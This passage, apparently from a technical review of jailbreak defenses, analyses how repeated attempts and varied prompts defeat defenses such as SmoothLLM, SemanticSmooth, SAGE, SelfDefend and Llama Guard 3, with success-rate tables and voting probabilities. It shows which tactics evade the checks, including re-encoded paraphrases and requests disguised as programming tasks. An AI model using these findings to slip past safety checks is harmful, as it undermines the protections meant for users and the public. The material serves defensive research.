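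Different rewrites suit different attacks. Correcting the spelling tends to disrupt GCG's gibberish but does nothing to a well-written story. A summary may drop the fictional setting that led the model to comply. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, rewarding refusals of attacks and correct answers to harmless prompts. It learned to choose summaries and new formats more often for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes more often for ordinary requests. So the network partly acts as an attack detector, and its choices may be worse on attacks unlike those it was trained on.

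Its training data included GCG and PAIR but not AutoDAN, an attack that improves handwritten jailbreaks by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best. The results for Vicuna 13B on 50 harmful requests were:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed on a harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
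| SemanticSmooth, learned choice of rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

The attacks in this table targeted the undefended model, and the researchers then sent the same prompts to the defended one. When the attacks targeted SemanticSmooth directly, PAIR's success rate rose from 20% to 34%, and AutoDAN's rose from 26% to 42%.

Rewriting doesn't always remove the part of a prompt that makes an attack work. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the gibberish from only 17. In the other 83, it turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to play a role or write in a particular format. Even so, GCG succeeded on only 12% of requests when SemanticSmooth used paraphrases alone.

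### How a vote changes the odds

Let q now be the chance that one randomly altered copy of a given prompt gets a harmful response. If the judge makes no mistakes and the copies are independent, a vote over five copies fails when three, four or five of them get one. The chance is

10 q³ (1 - q)² + 5 q⁴ (1 - q) + q⁵

At q = 0.3, the vote fails 16.3% of the time, so it cuts the risk roughly in half. At q = 0.6, it fails 68.3% of the time, so it makes a harmful response more likely. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, and adding copies strengthens this effect. With 21 copies, the vote fails 2.6% of the time at q = 0.3 and 83% at q = 0.6.

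A Best-of-N attacker performs the same operation as this defender, but succeeds if any of the responses is harmful, while the defender fails only if most of them are. The table applies both rules to five copies, and the last column shows what happens when an attacker makes 20 attempts against the vote:

| q | At least one of five copies gets a harmful response | Most of the five do, so the vote fails | The vote fails at least once in 20 attempts |
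|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 16% |
| 30% | 83% | 16.3% | 97% |
| 60% | 99% | 68.3% | over 99.99% |

The last column assumes that the system alters the prompt afresh on each attempt. The outcome of the vote is then random, so an attacker can resend the same prompt and may get a different result. At q = 0.3, the vote stops five out of six attempts, but at least one of 20 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. At q = 0.01, the vote is a very strong defense, because three unlikely responses have to occur in the same vote.

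That strength depends on q being low for every version of the request the attacker might send. Suppose one version in 100 has a q of 0.9 and the rest have a q of 0. The attacker would succeed on 0.90% of attempts if the system answered a single altered copy and 0.99% if it took a vote over five, so voting would slightly help the attacker. If every version had a q of 0.009, which gives the same average, the vote would fail less than once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker who sends a new version each time is therefore searching for one that survives the defender's changes, and a vote does little to stop such a version.

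### SemanticSmooth against repeated attempts

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth with 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. On each attempt, the defense made five paraphrases and took a vote. One attack disguised the request as a programming task and sent the same prompt every time. The other was standard Best-of-N, with new random character changes on each attempt. The table shows success rates without the defense and then with it:

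| Attack | Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% → 32.5% | 87.8% → 78.5% | 95% → 93% |
| Programming task | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% → 33.1% | 90.2% → 75.9% | 96% → 92% |
| Programming task | Gemma 2 9B | 51.7% → 2.8% | 82.0% → 18.5% | 97% → 54% |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% → 3.7% | 49.6% → 23.6% | 89% → 67% |
| Random changes | Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% → 11.4% | 54.2% → 42.8% | 92% → 84% |
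| Random changes | Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% → 1.9% | 23.5% → 12.5% | 62% → 41% |

With the programming task, the defense cut the success rate per attempt by about a third on Llama and Qwen. But the share of requests that succeeded within 100 attempts fell by only two percentage points on Llama and four on Qwen, which could be due to chance with 100 requests. Among the requests that succeeded on Llama, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 1.8 to 2.8. The defender had to produce five paraphrases, five responses and five judgments for every prompt the attacker sent.

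The defense worked much better on Gemma than on the other models, though without it the disguised requests succeeded about equally often on all of them. The vote may be part of the reason. If most paraphrases of a prompt still worked on Llama and Qwen but only a minority did on Gemma, the vote would have widened the gap between the models. Success rates for individual paraphrases would show whether this happened.

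The Gemma result also depends heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which found successes on 54% of the disguised requests, while WildGuard, a safety classifier, found successes on 94% from the same responses. Zhang and colleagues consider WildGuard less reliable here because it can flag a response that only repeats the harmful request, and SemanticSmooth's paraphrasing tends to restate the request.

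They also report that their setup differed from the published defense in a way that helped the defense. SemanticSmooth's voting judge saw the original request in plain words, whereas a real defender would have only the disguised or scrambled prompt. A deployed version would therefore probably stop fewer attacks than the table shows. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues describe a defense that only paraphrases. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, the learned choice of rewrites let through half as many PAIR and AutoDAN attacks as paraphrasing alone.

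## Safety checks whose verdict is itself random

SemanticSmooth paraphrases the prompt afresh on every attempt, so a prompt that it blocks once may get through the next time. The same can happen with any safety check that involves chance. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that a random defense is weaker than a fixed version of it, because an attacker can resubmit one input until the defense makes a mistake. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

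### Resubmitting the same input

Lucas and colleagues studied image classifiers, where the attacker wants at least one wrong label. Let p here be the chance that a randomized classifier labels a given image correctly. If the attacker submits the image N times and the attempts are independent, the classifier gets all N right with probability p^N.

A fixed version of the classifier draws its random noise once and then reuses it. It labels each image either correctly every time or wrongly every time, so N attempts are no better for the attacker than one. On average over the possible choices of noise, the share of images it labels correctly is E[p], where E means the average over images. Since p^N can't be larger than p when p is between 0 and 1,

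E[p^N] ≤ E[p]

The left side is the share of images on which all N attempts against the randomized classifier fail, and the right side is the same share for the fixed classifier. With more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if p is 0 or 1 for every image.

Suppose that p, the randomized classifier's probability of classifying an image correctly, is 1 for half of the images and 0.8 for the other half. On a single attempt, the randomized and fixed classifiers are both right 90% of the time. After 20 attempts per image, the randomized classifier has been right every time on just 50.6% of the images, while the fixed classifier has been right every time on 90%.

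The paper states the inequality for each image separately, but it holds only on average. In the example, the fixed classifier gets the same images wrong on every attempt, about 10% of the total. The randomized classifier has an 80% chance of getting each of those images right on the first attempt.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, the voting method for images on which SmoothLLM is based. They ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The fixed version used the same noise for every vote. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's at every vote size, including the original method's 100 copies. Larger votes gave more consistent results, which reduced the attacker's gain from resubmitting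 an image but did not eliminate it.

Randomness could still be useful if it made attacks harder to design, so the researchers tested the defenses against attacks that calculate small changes to an image. Randomized and fixed smoothing withstood these attacks about equally well once each vote used at least five copies. Fixing the noise did weaken a defense that cleans images with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, although alternating between three fixed patterns was enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. Fixed noise also invalidates the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing, since an attacker who knows the noise can tailor an image to it.

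A fixed verdict only protects against resubmitting exactly the same input. If the attacker changes even one character of the prompt, the check may reach a different verdict. Best-of-N jailbreaking changes the prompt on every attempt, so each attempt is still a new chance to pass the check.

### Checks that share a generation with the answer

A language model can often detect a jailbreak that it would still obey. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave 500 disguised harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model identified 84% of them as harmful when asked to judge them, but responded safely to only 8% when sent the same requests directly.

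SAGE, a defense by Ding and colleagues, adds instructions to the user's prompt asking the model to check for harmful content, including harmful tasks hidden inside innocent-looking ones, and then either refuse or help. The model produces its judgment and its answer in a single generation. On three small open models, SAGE cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 57–74% to 1–5%, and the paper reports an average defense rate of 99% over six models. Ding and colleagues ran all of these tests at a temperature of 0, so the results show how often the most likely response was safe. They are weak evidence of how well SAGE would stop an attacker who can retry at a higher temperature.

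At a temperature of 1, SAGE's verdict is random because the model samples the text of its own judgment. Each new attempt samples a new safety decision along with a new answer.

In *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a second model checks the prompt while the target model is already writing its answer, and the system uses the result to decide whether to release that answer. The check adds almost no delay because it usually produces only a word or two for a harmless prompt. With GPT-4 as both target and checker, attacks succeeded about 5% of the time on average, and the share of ordinary prompts that got through fell by 2.77%.

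Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with SelfDefend in July 2026. They ran SelfDefend's checker at a temperature of 0, so its verdict was fixed. The attack was a fixed re-encoding of each of 100 harmful requests, sent 100 times without any change. The researchers did this once with the target model at a temperature of 1 and once at 0. They also tested LLM Self Defense, in which the target model judges its own finished answer in a second call, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. The table shows how many of the 100 requests got at least one harmful answer at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0:

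| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| LLM Self Defense | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 | not tested |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 | not tested |

#### What the undefended control adds

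Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from the target's answers as well as from any verdict it produces, so an attack would do worse even if the verdict played no part. The undefended model gives a measure of that effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, successful requests fell by 14% without a defense, from 96 to 83, and by 73% under SAGE, from 59 to 16. The difference of 59 percentage points estimates how much SAGE increased the result's dependence on sampling.

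The next table gives this extra drop for both defenses, with 95% intervals that Zhang and colleagues calculated by resampling the requests:

| Model | SAGE | SelfDefend | SAGE minus SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 (44 to 73) | 25 (5 to 44) | 34 (9 to 60) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 (64 to 93) | 8 (-7 to 24) | 74 (49 to 94) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76 (68 to 85) | -5 (-18 to 18) | 81 (57 to 95) |
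| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 (3 to 52) | 2 (-24 to 26) | 27 (-7 to 60) |

On the three smaller models, SAGE clearly depended more on sampling than SelfDefend did. On the 70B model, the interval for the difference includes zero, so it's unclear which depended on it more. The intervals are wide partly because the calculation divides by small numbers. When a defense loses only 18 requests at temperature 1, a change of two or three requests changes the percentage a lot.

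Changing the target's temperature can't affect a checker that always runs at 0, so the direction of the result was predictable, but its size was not. On all four models, SAGE added 1.9 to 6.8 times as much sensitivity to sampling as the undefended model had.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of a sampled verdict, because SelfDefend differs from SAGE in using a separate model and a separate call, as well as in the checker's temperature. LLM Self Defense uses the same model but a separate call, and its extra drops (38, 8 and 23 points on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen and Gemma) were smaller than SAGE's on every model. This is some evidence that combining the judgment and the answer in one generation makes the problem worse. The study did not run SelfDefend's checker at a temperature of 1, which would test the effect of the verdict's own randomness more directly.

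Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with a fixed verdict, but they did not measure how much delay it would add or how many harmless requests it would refuse. The fixed verdict also did not always do better in absolute terms. At temperature 1, SAGE lost fewer requests than SelfDefend on Qwen and Gemma, so a sampled verdict can still do better over 100 attempts if it rarely fails on any one of them.

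#### Why SAGE works better on some models

SAGE failed to block almost five times as many requests on Llama 3.1 8B as on Gemma, although the two models were about equally vulnerable without it. The models seem to respond differently to its instructions. Qwen and Gemma opened 97.3% of their responses with a refusal, compared with 69.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and only 33.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Llama model often wrote out the analysis SAGE requires without acting on it.

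Making the model finish its analysis with an explicit verdict weakened SAGE on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would help. The number of requests lost rose from 22 to 86 on Qwen and from 8 to 37 on Gemma. Asking for a verdict without any analysis also weakened SAGE on every model. A provider that rewords such a check would need to test it again on its own model.

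### Why a high blocking rate can mislead

On Gemma at a temperature of 1, 99.8% of single attempts against SAGE failed, compared with 95.6% against Llama Guard 3. But after 100 attempts per request, attacks had succeeded at least once on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3. That difference is too small to rank the defenses, but SAGE was not clearly safer against an attacker who could retry, even though far fewer single attempts succeeded against it.

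The number of successes per request explains this. Each defense faced 10,000 attempts. About 23 succeeded against SAGE, roughly two for each of the 12 requests that got past it. About 444 succeeded against Llama Guard 3, roughly 44 for each of the ten that got past it. Llama Guard 3's verdict on an unchanged prompt hardly ever varies, so nearly all of its failures fell on a few requests, and resubmitting the others achieved nothing. SAGE's rare failures were spread more thinly, and further attempts would probably have got new requests past it.

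When failures are spread this thinly, the number of failed requests is also unstable. In another round of tests on Gemma, SAGE failed on 15 requests in the first run and 8 in a repeat, although the attack success rate per attempt barely changed (0.22% and 0.20%).

In that other round, which used a slightly different version of the re-encoding, Zhang and colleagues also graded how useful the successful answers were. GPT-5 mini sorted them into answers that only gestured at the task, answers that described it in general terms, and answers with specific details that someone could act on. The results under SAGE were:

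| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Requests lost in 100 attempts | Requests with an operationally useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 67 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.8% | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 15 | 1 |

The last column is the better guide to real harm. It suggests a serious failure on Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemma gave only one useful answer, which is too few to distinguish from none. GPT-5 mini assigned the grades, and no human has checked them on these responses.

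### Why a fixed classifier fails under varied inputs

A classifier with a fixed verdict makes one decision per distinct prompt. An attacker who sends 100 different versions of a request gets 100 decisions, and one mistake is enough to get past it. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of re-encoding a request from the effect of varying it, again with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer:

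| What the attacker sent | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Random paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| The fixed re-encoding, unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Re-encoded paraphrases | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The two defenses have almost opposite weaknesses. SAGE resisted random character changes, the standard form of Best-of-N, well, but re-encoding the request raised its losses from 7 to 67 even without varying the prompt. Varying the re-encoded prompt added only seven more losses, which could be due to chance, but it raised Llama Guard 3's losses from 13 to 57.

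Of the 100 re-encoded requests, ten passed the classifier on every attempt, 86 never passed, and four got mixed results. When the attacker used random character changes instead, only 2.6% of the prompts passed, compared with 13.2% for the fixed re-encoding. But 53 of the 100 requests had at least one version that passed, compared with 14 for the re-encoding. If every version had had the same 2.6% chance of passing, about 93 requests would have had one that passed, so requests vary in difficulty for the classifier as they do for models.

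A request that gets past the classifier can still be refused by the target model. Of the 53 requests that passed in some scrambled version, 16 got a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 14 that passed in the re-encoded form. A scrambled version often got through only once or twice, and the target model refuses such requests most of the time.

#### Normalizing the text

A defender could try to undo the attacker's changes before the classifier reads the prompt. If 100 versions of a prompt all reduced to the same text, the classifier would make one decision instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues tried this by standardizing special characters, lowercasing all letters and removing extra spaces.

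All 100 versions were still different after this step, because it removed the random capitalization but left the scrambled letters and wrong characters in place. Together with the classifier WildGuard, the step let at least one version through for 93 of the 100 requests. This defense cut the success rate of a single attempt from 11.3% to 6.3%, but over 100 attempts the attack still succeeded on 78 requests, compared with 89 without a defense.

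Normalization without a classifier slightly helped the attacker. The success rate per attempt on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 11.3% to 15.0%, probably because the tidier text was also easier for the target model to read. Correcting spelling might turn more of the versions into the same text, but it would do little against paraphrases.

Paraphrases and character changes also affected the two classifiers differently. With the normalization step, WildGuard let through at least one version of 67 requests when the attacker paraphrased them and 93 when the attacker changed characters. Llama Guard 3, working alone, let through 86 with paraphrases and 53 with character changes. The attacker sent about 100 distinct prompts per request in each case, so the number of versions alone doesn't determine how many requests get through. The result also depends on whether the changes affect the features that a particular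 classifier relies on. A provider can measure this by counting the prompts that pass, without generating or judging any answers.

SAGE and a classifier might work well together because their weaknesses differ. However, re-encoded paraphrases defeated each of them on more than half of the requests, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination.

### Voting over several verdicts

A defender can make a sampled verdict more consistent by drawing it several times. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a screen designed to stop Best-of-N jailbreaking. Before the target model sees a prompt, an evaluator model reads it, writes out its reasoning, and then answers "yes" if the prompt could be dangerous to answer or looks like a jailbreak attempt, and "no" otherwise. Over the repeated verdicts, each "yes" adds two points and each "no"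 subtracts one, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive.

More than a third of the verdicts therefore have to be "yes" for a block. The researchers drew five verdicts when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the evaluator, so two were enough. They drew 25 with the less consistent Llama 3 8B, which meant that nine were needed. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that a prompt gets through is:

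| Chance that one verdict is "yes" | One verdict | Five verdicts | 25 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97.7% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 80% | 73.7% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.05% | less than 0.001% |

As with SmoothLLM's vote, more draws make the outcome more certain in either direction, but the dividing line is a third instead of a half. If a prompt's chance of a "yes" verdict is above a third, drawing more verdicts greatly reduces what an attacker can gain by resubmitting it. For example, if that chance is 90%, a screen with one verdict would almost certainly let the prompt through at least once in 100 attempts. With five verdicts per attempt, the chance of it getting through at least once is about 4.5%.

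Armstrong and colleagues tested the screen on six sets of prompts, including the successful jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues had published and a large replication of the attack on Llama 3 8B:

| Prompts | Blocked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blocked with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 published jailbreaks | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 successful prompts from the replication | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 unsuccessful prompts from the replication | 99.5% | 100% |
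| 1,590 new random versions | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 159 original harmful requests | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 ordinary prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

The blocking rates are very high, with almost no false alarms. The small Llama model did about as well as Claude, and it blocked nearly all the prompts that had worked on it when it was the target. The random changes that help a prompt get past a model's training also seem to make the prompt look more suspicious to an evaluator told to watch for jailbreaks. For the same reason, the evaluator might flag harmless prompts with many typing errors, but the 250 ordinary prompts did not test this.

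Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the screen makes the attack about 500 times harder, which would be right if one successful prompt in 500 got through and every request had the same chance. But most of the prompts that the evaluators missed came from a handful of milder requests, such as those for persuasive articles on political topics, and several were versions of one request for racist abuse. The screen may therefore multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs by far less than 500 for those requests, and by much more for the most dangerous ones.

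The replication also gives a rough idea of what a persistent attacker could still achieve. It made 795,000 attempts on 159 requests and counted 26,946 successes. If the Llama evaluator misses 0.2% of successful prompts, about 54 of those would have got past it. The 95% interval for the miss rate gives a range of about 5 to 194, and the model that judged the attempts may have counted some failures as successes. The researchers screened stored prompts. They did not test attacks that keep searching against the whole system or attacks designed to fool the evaluator.

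The evaluator worked less well when it read the target's responses instead of the prompts. It blocked only 760 of the 1,000 responses to successful prompts, perhaps because its standard of harm differed from the original judge's. But it blocked the responses to all three successful prompts that one of the prompt evaluators had missed, so using both checks could stop more attacks than either alone.

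### Checking that the attempts differ

A test with repeated attempts can make a sampled verdict look much safer than it is if the attempts all produce the same result. At temperature 0, SAGE on Gemma withstood 100 copies of every re-encoded request, but at temperature 1 it failed on 12 of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in their own earlier work and then checked 95 stored sets of results for it. It appeared only in tests where the attack sent the same prompt every time, affecting six of the 18 sets in one round and some sets from three earlier rounds. They raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and reran the entire 18-set round.

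In the main tests, the median share of distinct responses per request was at least 97%. Rewording SAGE's instructions made the refusals more alike, which lowered the median to as little as 79%.

If a defense always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, a tester also needs to count the distinct prompts. When 100 copies of one prompt pass a classifier, the test covers only one classifier decision, even if the target model writes 100 different answers. Attacks got past Llama Guard 3 on 13 requests when the test repeated the same prompt for each request, and on 57 when the prompts varied.

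## Whether repeated sampling favors the attacker

An attacker with 10,000 attempts needs only one harmful response, so the defender has to stop every attempt. If a defense stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 gets through is 99.995%. To hold the attacker's total chance of success to 1%, the defense can fail on only about one attempt in a million. By this argument, any defense with some chance of failure will eventually fail if the attacker keeps trying.

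The argument assumes that the defense has a fixed chance of failing on each attempt. But a defender can also sample repeatedly, and each extra draw may lower that chance. Whether repeated sampling favors the attacker then depends on how fast k, the defender's draws per attempt, has to grow as N grows. The figures below are calculated from simple formulas, not measured, unless they come from a named study.

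### How many draws the defender needs

Take a system that ranks k responses perfectly and always returns the safest. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p^k, so the attacker's total chance of success over N attempts is

1 - (1 - p^k)^N

When this is small, it is close to N × p^k. Setting N × p^k equal to δ, the highest total risk the defender will accept, gives

k ≈ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/p)

The table shows the draws needed to keep the total risk below 1%:

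| Attacker's attempts | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 88 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12 | 132 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 16 | 175 | 360 |

At p = 0.3, the defender needs only four more draws to offset a hundredfold increase in the attacker's attempts, so repeated sampling favors the defender in this idealized case.

The attacker does much better by raising p than by raising N. Against 12 draws, a prompt with p = 0.3 has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 10,000 attempts, while a prompt with p = 0.95 has a 54% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

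### When some versions almost always work

A Best-of-N attacker sends a new version of the request each time, and the versions differ in q, the chance that a given version gets a harmful response. The chance that an attempt beats the defense is the average of q^k over all versions, which can be much larger than p^k.

Suppose that q follows a Beta distribution across versions, with parameters a and c. (Feng and colleagues used the same family of curves for differences between requests.) The average of q^k is

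[Γ(a + c) / Γ(a)] × [Γ(a + k) / Γ(a + c + k)]

For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(-c), so the risk per attempt falls as a power of k instead of exponentially. After k draws, nearly all the remaining risk comes from versions with a q within about 1/k of 1, and the share of such versions shrinks only as k^(-c). The defender therefore needs

k ≈ ([Γ(a + c) / Γ(a)] × N/δ)^(1/c)

so k grows as a power of N. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a = c = 1), holding the total risk to 1% over 10,000 attempts takes nearly a million draws per prompt. With a = 1 and c = 2, which makes versions with a q near 1 rarer, it takes about 1,400.

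Protection again grows exponentially with k if q has a ceiling below 1. If no version has a q above 0.8, the average of q^k can't exceed 0.8^k, and 62 draws are enough for 10,000 attempts. So the result depends on whether the attacker can find versions that work nearly every time.

### What the measured prompts suggest

Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts worked again 15% to 46% of the time at temperature 1, depending on the model. If every successful prompt had a q of 0.46, 18 draws would keep the risk to 1% over 10,000 attempts. But an average of 46% could mean that nearly half of the successful prompts always work and the rest almost never do.

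Even a few versions that always work would be enough for the attacker, because no number of draws would stop them. If p is 1% and one success in 100 comes from such a version, they make up one in 10,000 versions. An attacker who tries 10,000 versions then has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Biroli drew many responses to each version, so his barrier model gives more detail. In it, the barrier that depends only on the request sets a ceiling on q. For a typical request, his fits put this ceiling at about 16% for Qwen 2.5 3B and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. To estimate the barriers, however, he replaced the hard ceiling with a Beta distribution, which tapers off smoothly toward 1. Its parameters are about a = 0.41 and c = 8 for Qwen, and his formulas imply about a = 0.14 and c = 1.7 for Llama.

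The choice makes little difference to his predictions of attack success, which depend mostly on versions with a low q. It matters a great deal for the defender, who has to worry about versions with a high q. The next table shows the draws needed to keep the total risk below 1% on a typical request:

| Attacker's attempts | Qwen 2.5 3B, hard ceiling | Qwen 2.5 3B, Beta | Llama 3.1 8B, hard ceiling | Llama 3.1 8B, Beta |
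|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 11 | about 70 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 13 | 19 | about 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 26 | 28 | about 16,000 |

Selection looks practical on Qwen either way, but on Llama the same experiment is consistent with anywhere from 19 to about 1,100 draws, because it provides little information about the most successful versions.

Some requests are also much easier than the typical one on Llama. In Biroli's fitted model, q reaches 1 for 6.8% of the combinations of request and version on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.7% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.01% on Qwen 2.5 3B. The Llama cases come from about a quarter of the requests, for which extra draws would achieve almost nothing.

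The judge may have made the defender's position look worse than it was. When Biroli rescored the Qwen 2.5 3B responses with a stricter judge, the typical ceiling fell from 16% to about 0.9%. At that ceiling, three draws would be enough against 10,000 attempts.

#### Attacks that search for reliable prompts

An attacker can also raise p with GCG, the automated search for adversarial text that SmoothLLM was designed to stop. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG's prompts succeeded on the first attempt for 99.1% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 100% to Mistral 7B, but only 23.7% to Llama 2 7B. If the models sampled their answers, an average of 99.1% would mean that at least 95% of attempts on Vicuna still got five harmful responses out of five, so selection would be nearly useless there. However, these are weakly protected models from 2023, and the test counted any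 response that contained none of a list of refusal phrases as a success.

*Align to Misalign* (Koo et al., 2026) describes a newer attack that jointly improves its prompts and the judge that scores them. It reports success on 88% of requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% of those to Claude 4 Sonnet. Because these figures are shares of requests, they don't show how often each final prompt would work if sent again.

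Refining prompts step by step may also add less than it seems. Beetham and colleagues tested PAIR, the attack that rewrites a request after each refusal, on GPT-3.5 with a limit of 90 attempts. It succeeded on 98.8% of requests with three rounds of refinement and on 92.7% when all 90 attempts were independent, so most of its success in this test came from repetition.

The defender can also accidentally lose the benefit of extra draws by using greedy decoding, which makes k responses to one prompt nearly identical, so the system has no real choice among them. A provider that lets users set the temperature to 0 would have to ignore that setting when it draws responses for a safety check.

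### An imperfect judge over many attempts

A system that can refuse doesn't have to return one of its draws, but its judge will make mistakes. The earlier example had an attack with a p of 0.9, five draws and a judge that made 5% errors in both directions. Over N attempts, the attacker's chances of at least one success become:

| Rule | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
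|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, checked | 36.9% | 99.0% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Return any draw that passes | 84.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Refuse if most are flagged | 6.9% | 50.8% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Refuse if any is flagged | 0.02% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 15.9% |

Only the strict rule in the last row remains effective against repeated attempts. Two more draws would bring its risk at 10,000 attempts below 1%, but would also raise the share of harmless requests refused from 23% to 30%. The number of draws needed grows slowly with N, but adding draws makes the system refuse ordinary users more often.

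The strict rule works so well here partly because 0.9 is a poor choice of p for the attacker. Most of the draws are harmful, so the judge has five good chances to notice the attack. A prompt that rarely produces anything harmful gives the judge much less evidence. Against the same rule, the attacker's chances depend on p as follows:

| p | One attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
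| 1% | 0.04% | 3.8% | 98.0% |
| 21% | 0.35% | 29.7% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 0.002% | 0.17% | 15.9% |

The attacker's best choice is about 21%, which gives one harmful response in five on average. Doubling the draws to ten would lower the highest risk per attempt only from 0.35% to 0.13%, and the system would refuse 40% of harmless requests.

At low p, the rules differ little. An attack succeeds only if a harmful response appears and the judge misses it, which happens on about p × m of attempts, where m is the judge's miss rate. Ranking the draws by safety can help here. If four of the five draws are harmless, a judge with graded scores may prefer one of them even when the harmful draw also passes. A sensible design would therefore refuse if the judge flags any draw, and otherwise return the response with the best safety score.

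#### Mistakes that repeat

These calculations assume that the judge's errors on different draws are independent. If the judge instead misses the harm in every response to one in 100 versions of a request, the strict rule lets through about 0.9% of attempts at p = 0.9. An attacker who sends a new version each time then has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 500.

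Retrying a request with different wording doesn't help an attacker if the judge's errors depend on the request's subject instead of its wording. If the judge misses 1% of requests for this reason, the attacker succeeds almost immediately on those and gains nothing by retrying the others. A provider would therefore need to know whether its judge misses particular wordings or particular subjects.

Biroli found that the false alarm rate varied between requests. His hand checks imply that his main judge wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless responses from Qwen 2.5 3B overall, but only about 1.4% on the 20 hardest requests. The miss rate may vary too, but his data don't show it directly.

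Biroli's hand labels suggest that a 5% miss rate is optimistic for small open judges. He labeled 500 responses, and three of the 96 that both of his judges had passed were harmful. The judges had passed about 3.8 million responses in all. If 3% of those were harmful, the two judges together missed about 80% of the harmful responses. This estimate is very rough because it is based on three cases, and Biroli counted even partial or degraded answers as harmful.

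### Who pays for the extra samples

The provider has to run its defense on every prompt because it doesn't know which ones are attacks. If a service answers a million prompts a day and uses 12 draws for each, it generates 11 million extra responses every day, while the attacker sends 10,000 prompts once.

If the attacker goes from 10,000 attempts to a million, the defender needs four more draws per prompt at p = 0.3, or another 4 million responses a day. The attacker's compute rises a hundredfold and the defender's by a third, but the defender still uses more in total.

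A provider could reserve the extra draws for prompts that a lightweight first check flags as suspicious. If the check flags 2% of prompts for 12 draws each and the rest get one, the average falls to 1.22 draws per prompt. An attack that the check misses would then face only one draw.

The formulas also leave out the work of identifying which responses succeeded. In Biroli's hand check, only 14% of the responses his main judge had flagged were harmful, so an attacker using that judge would read about seven flagged responses for each harmful one. The stricter judge was right 79% of the time, but it caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one of the judges had flagged. For a technical request, an attacker without the relevant expertise may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

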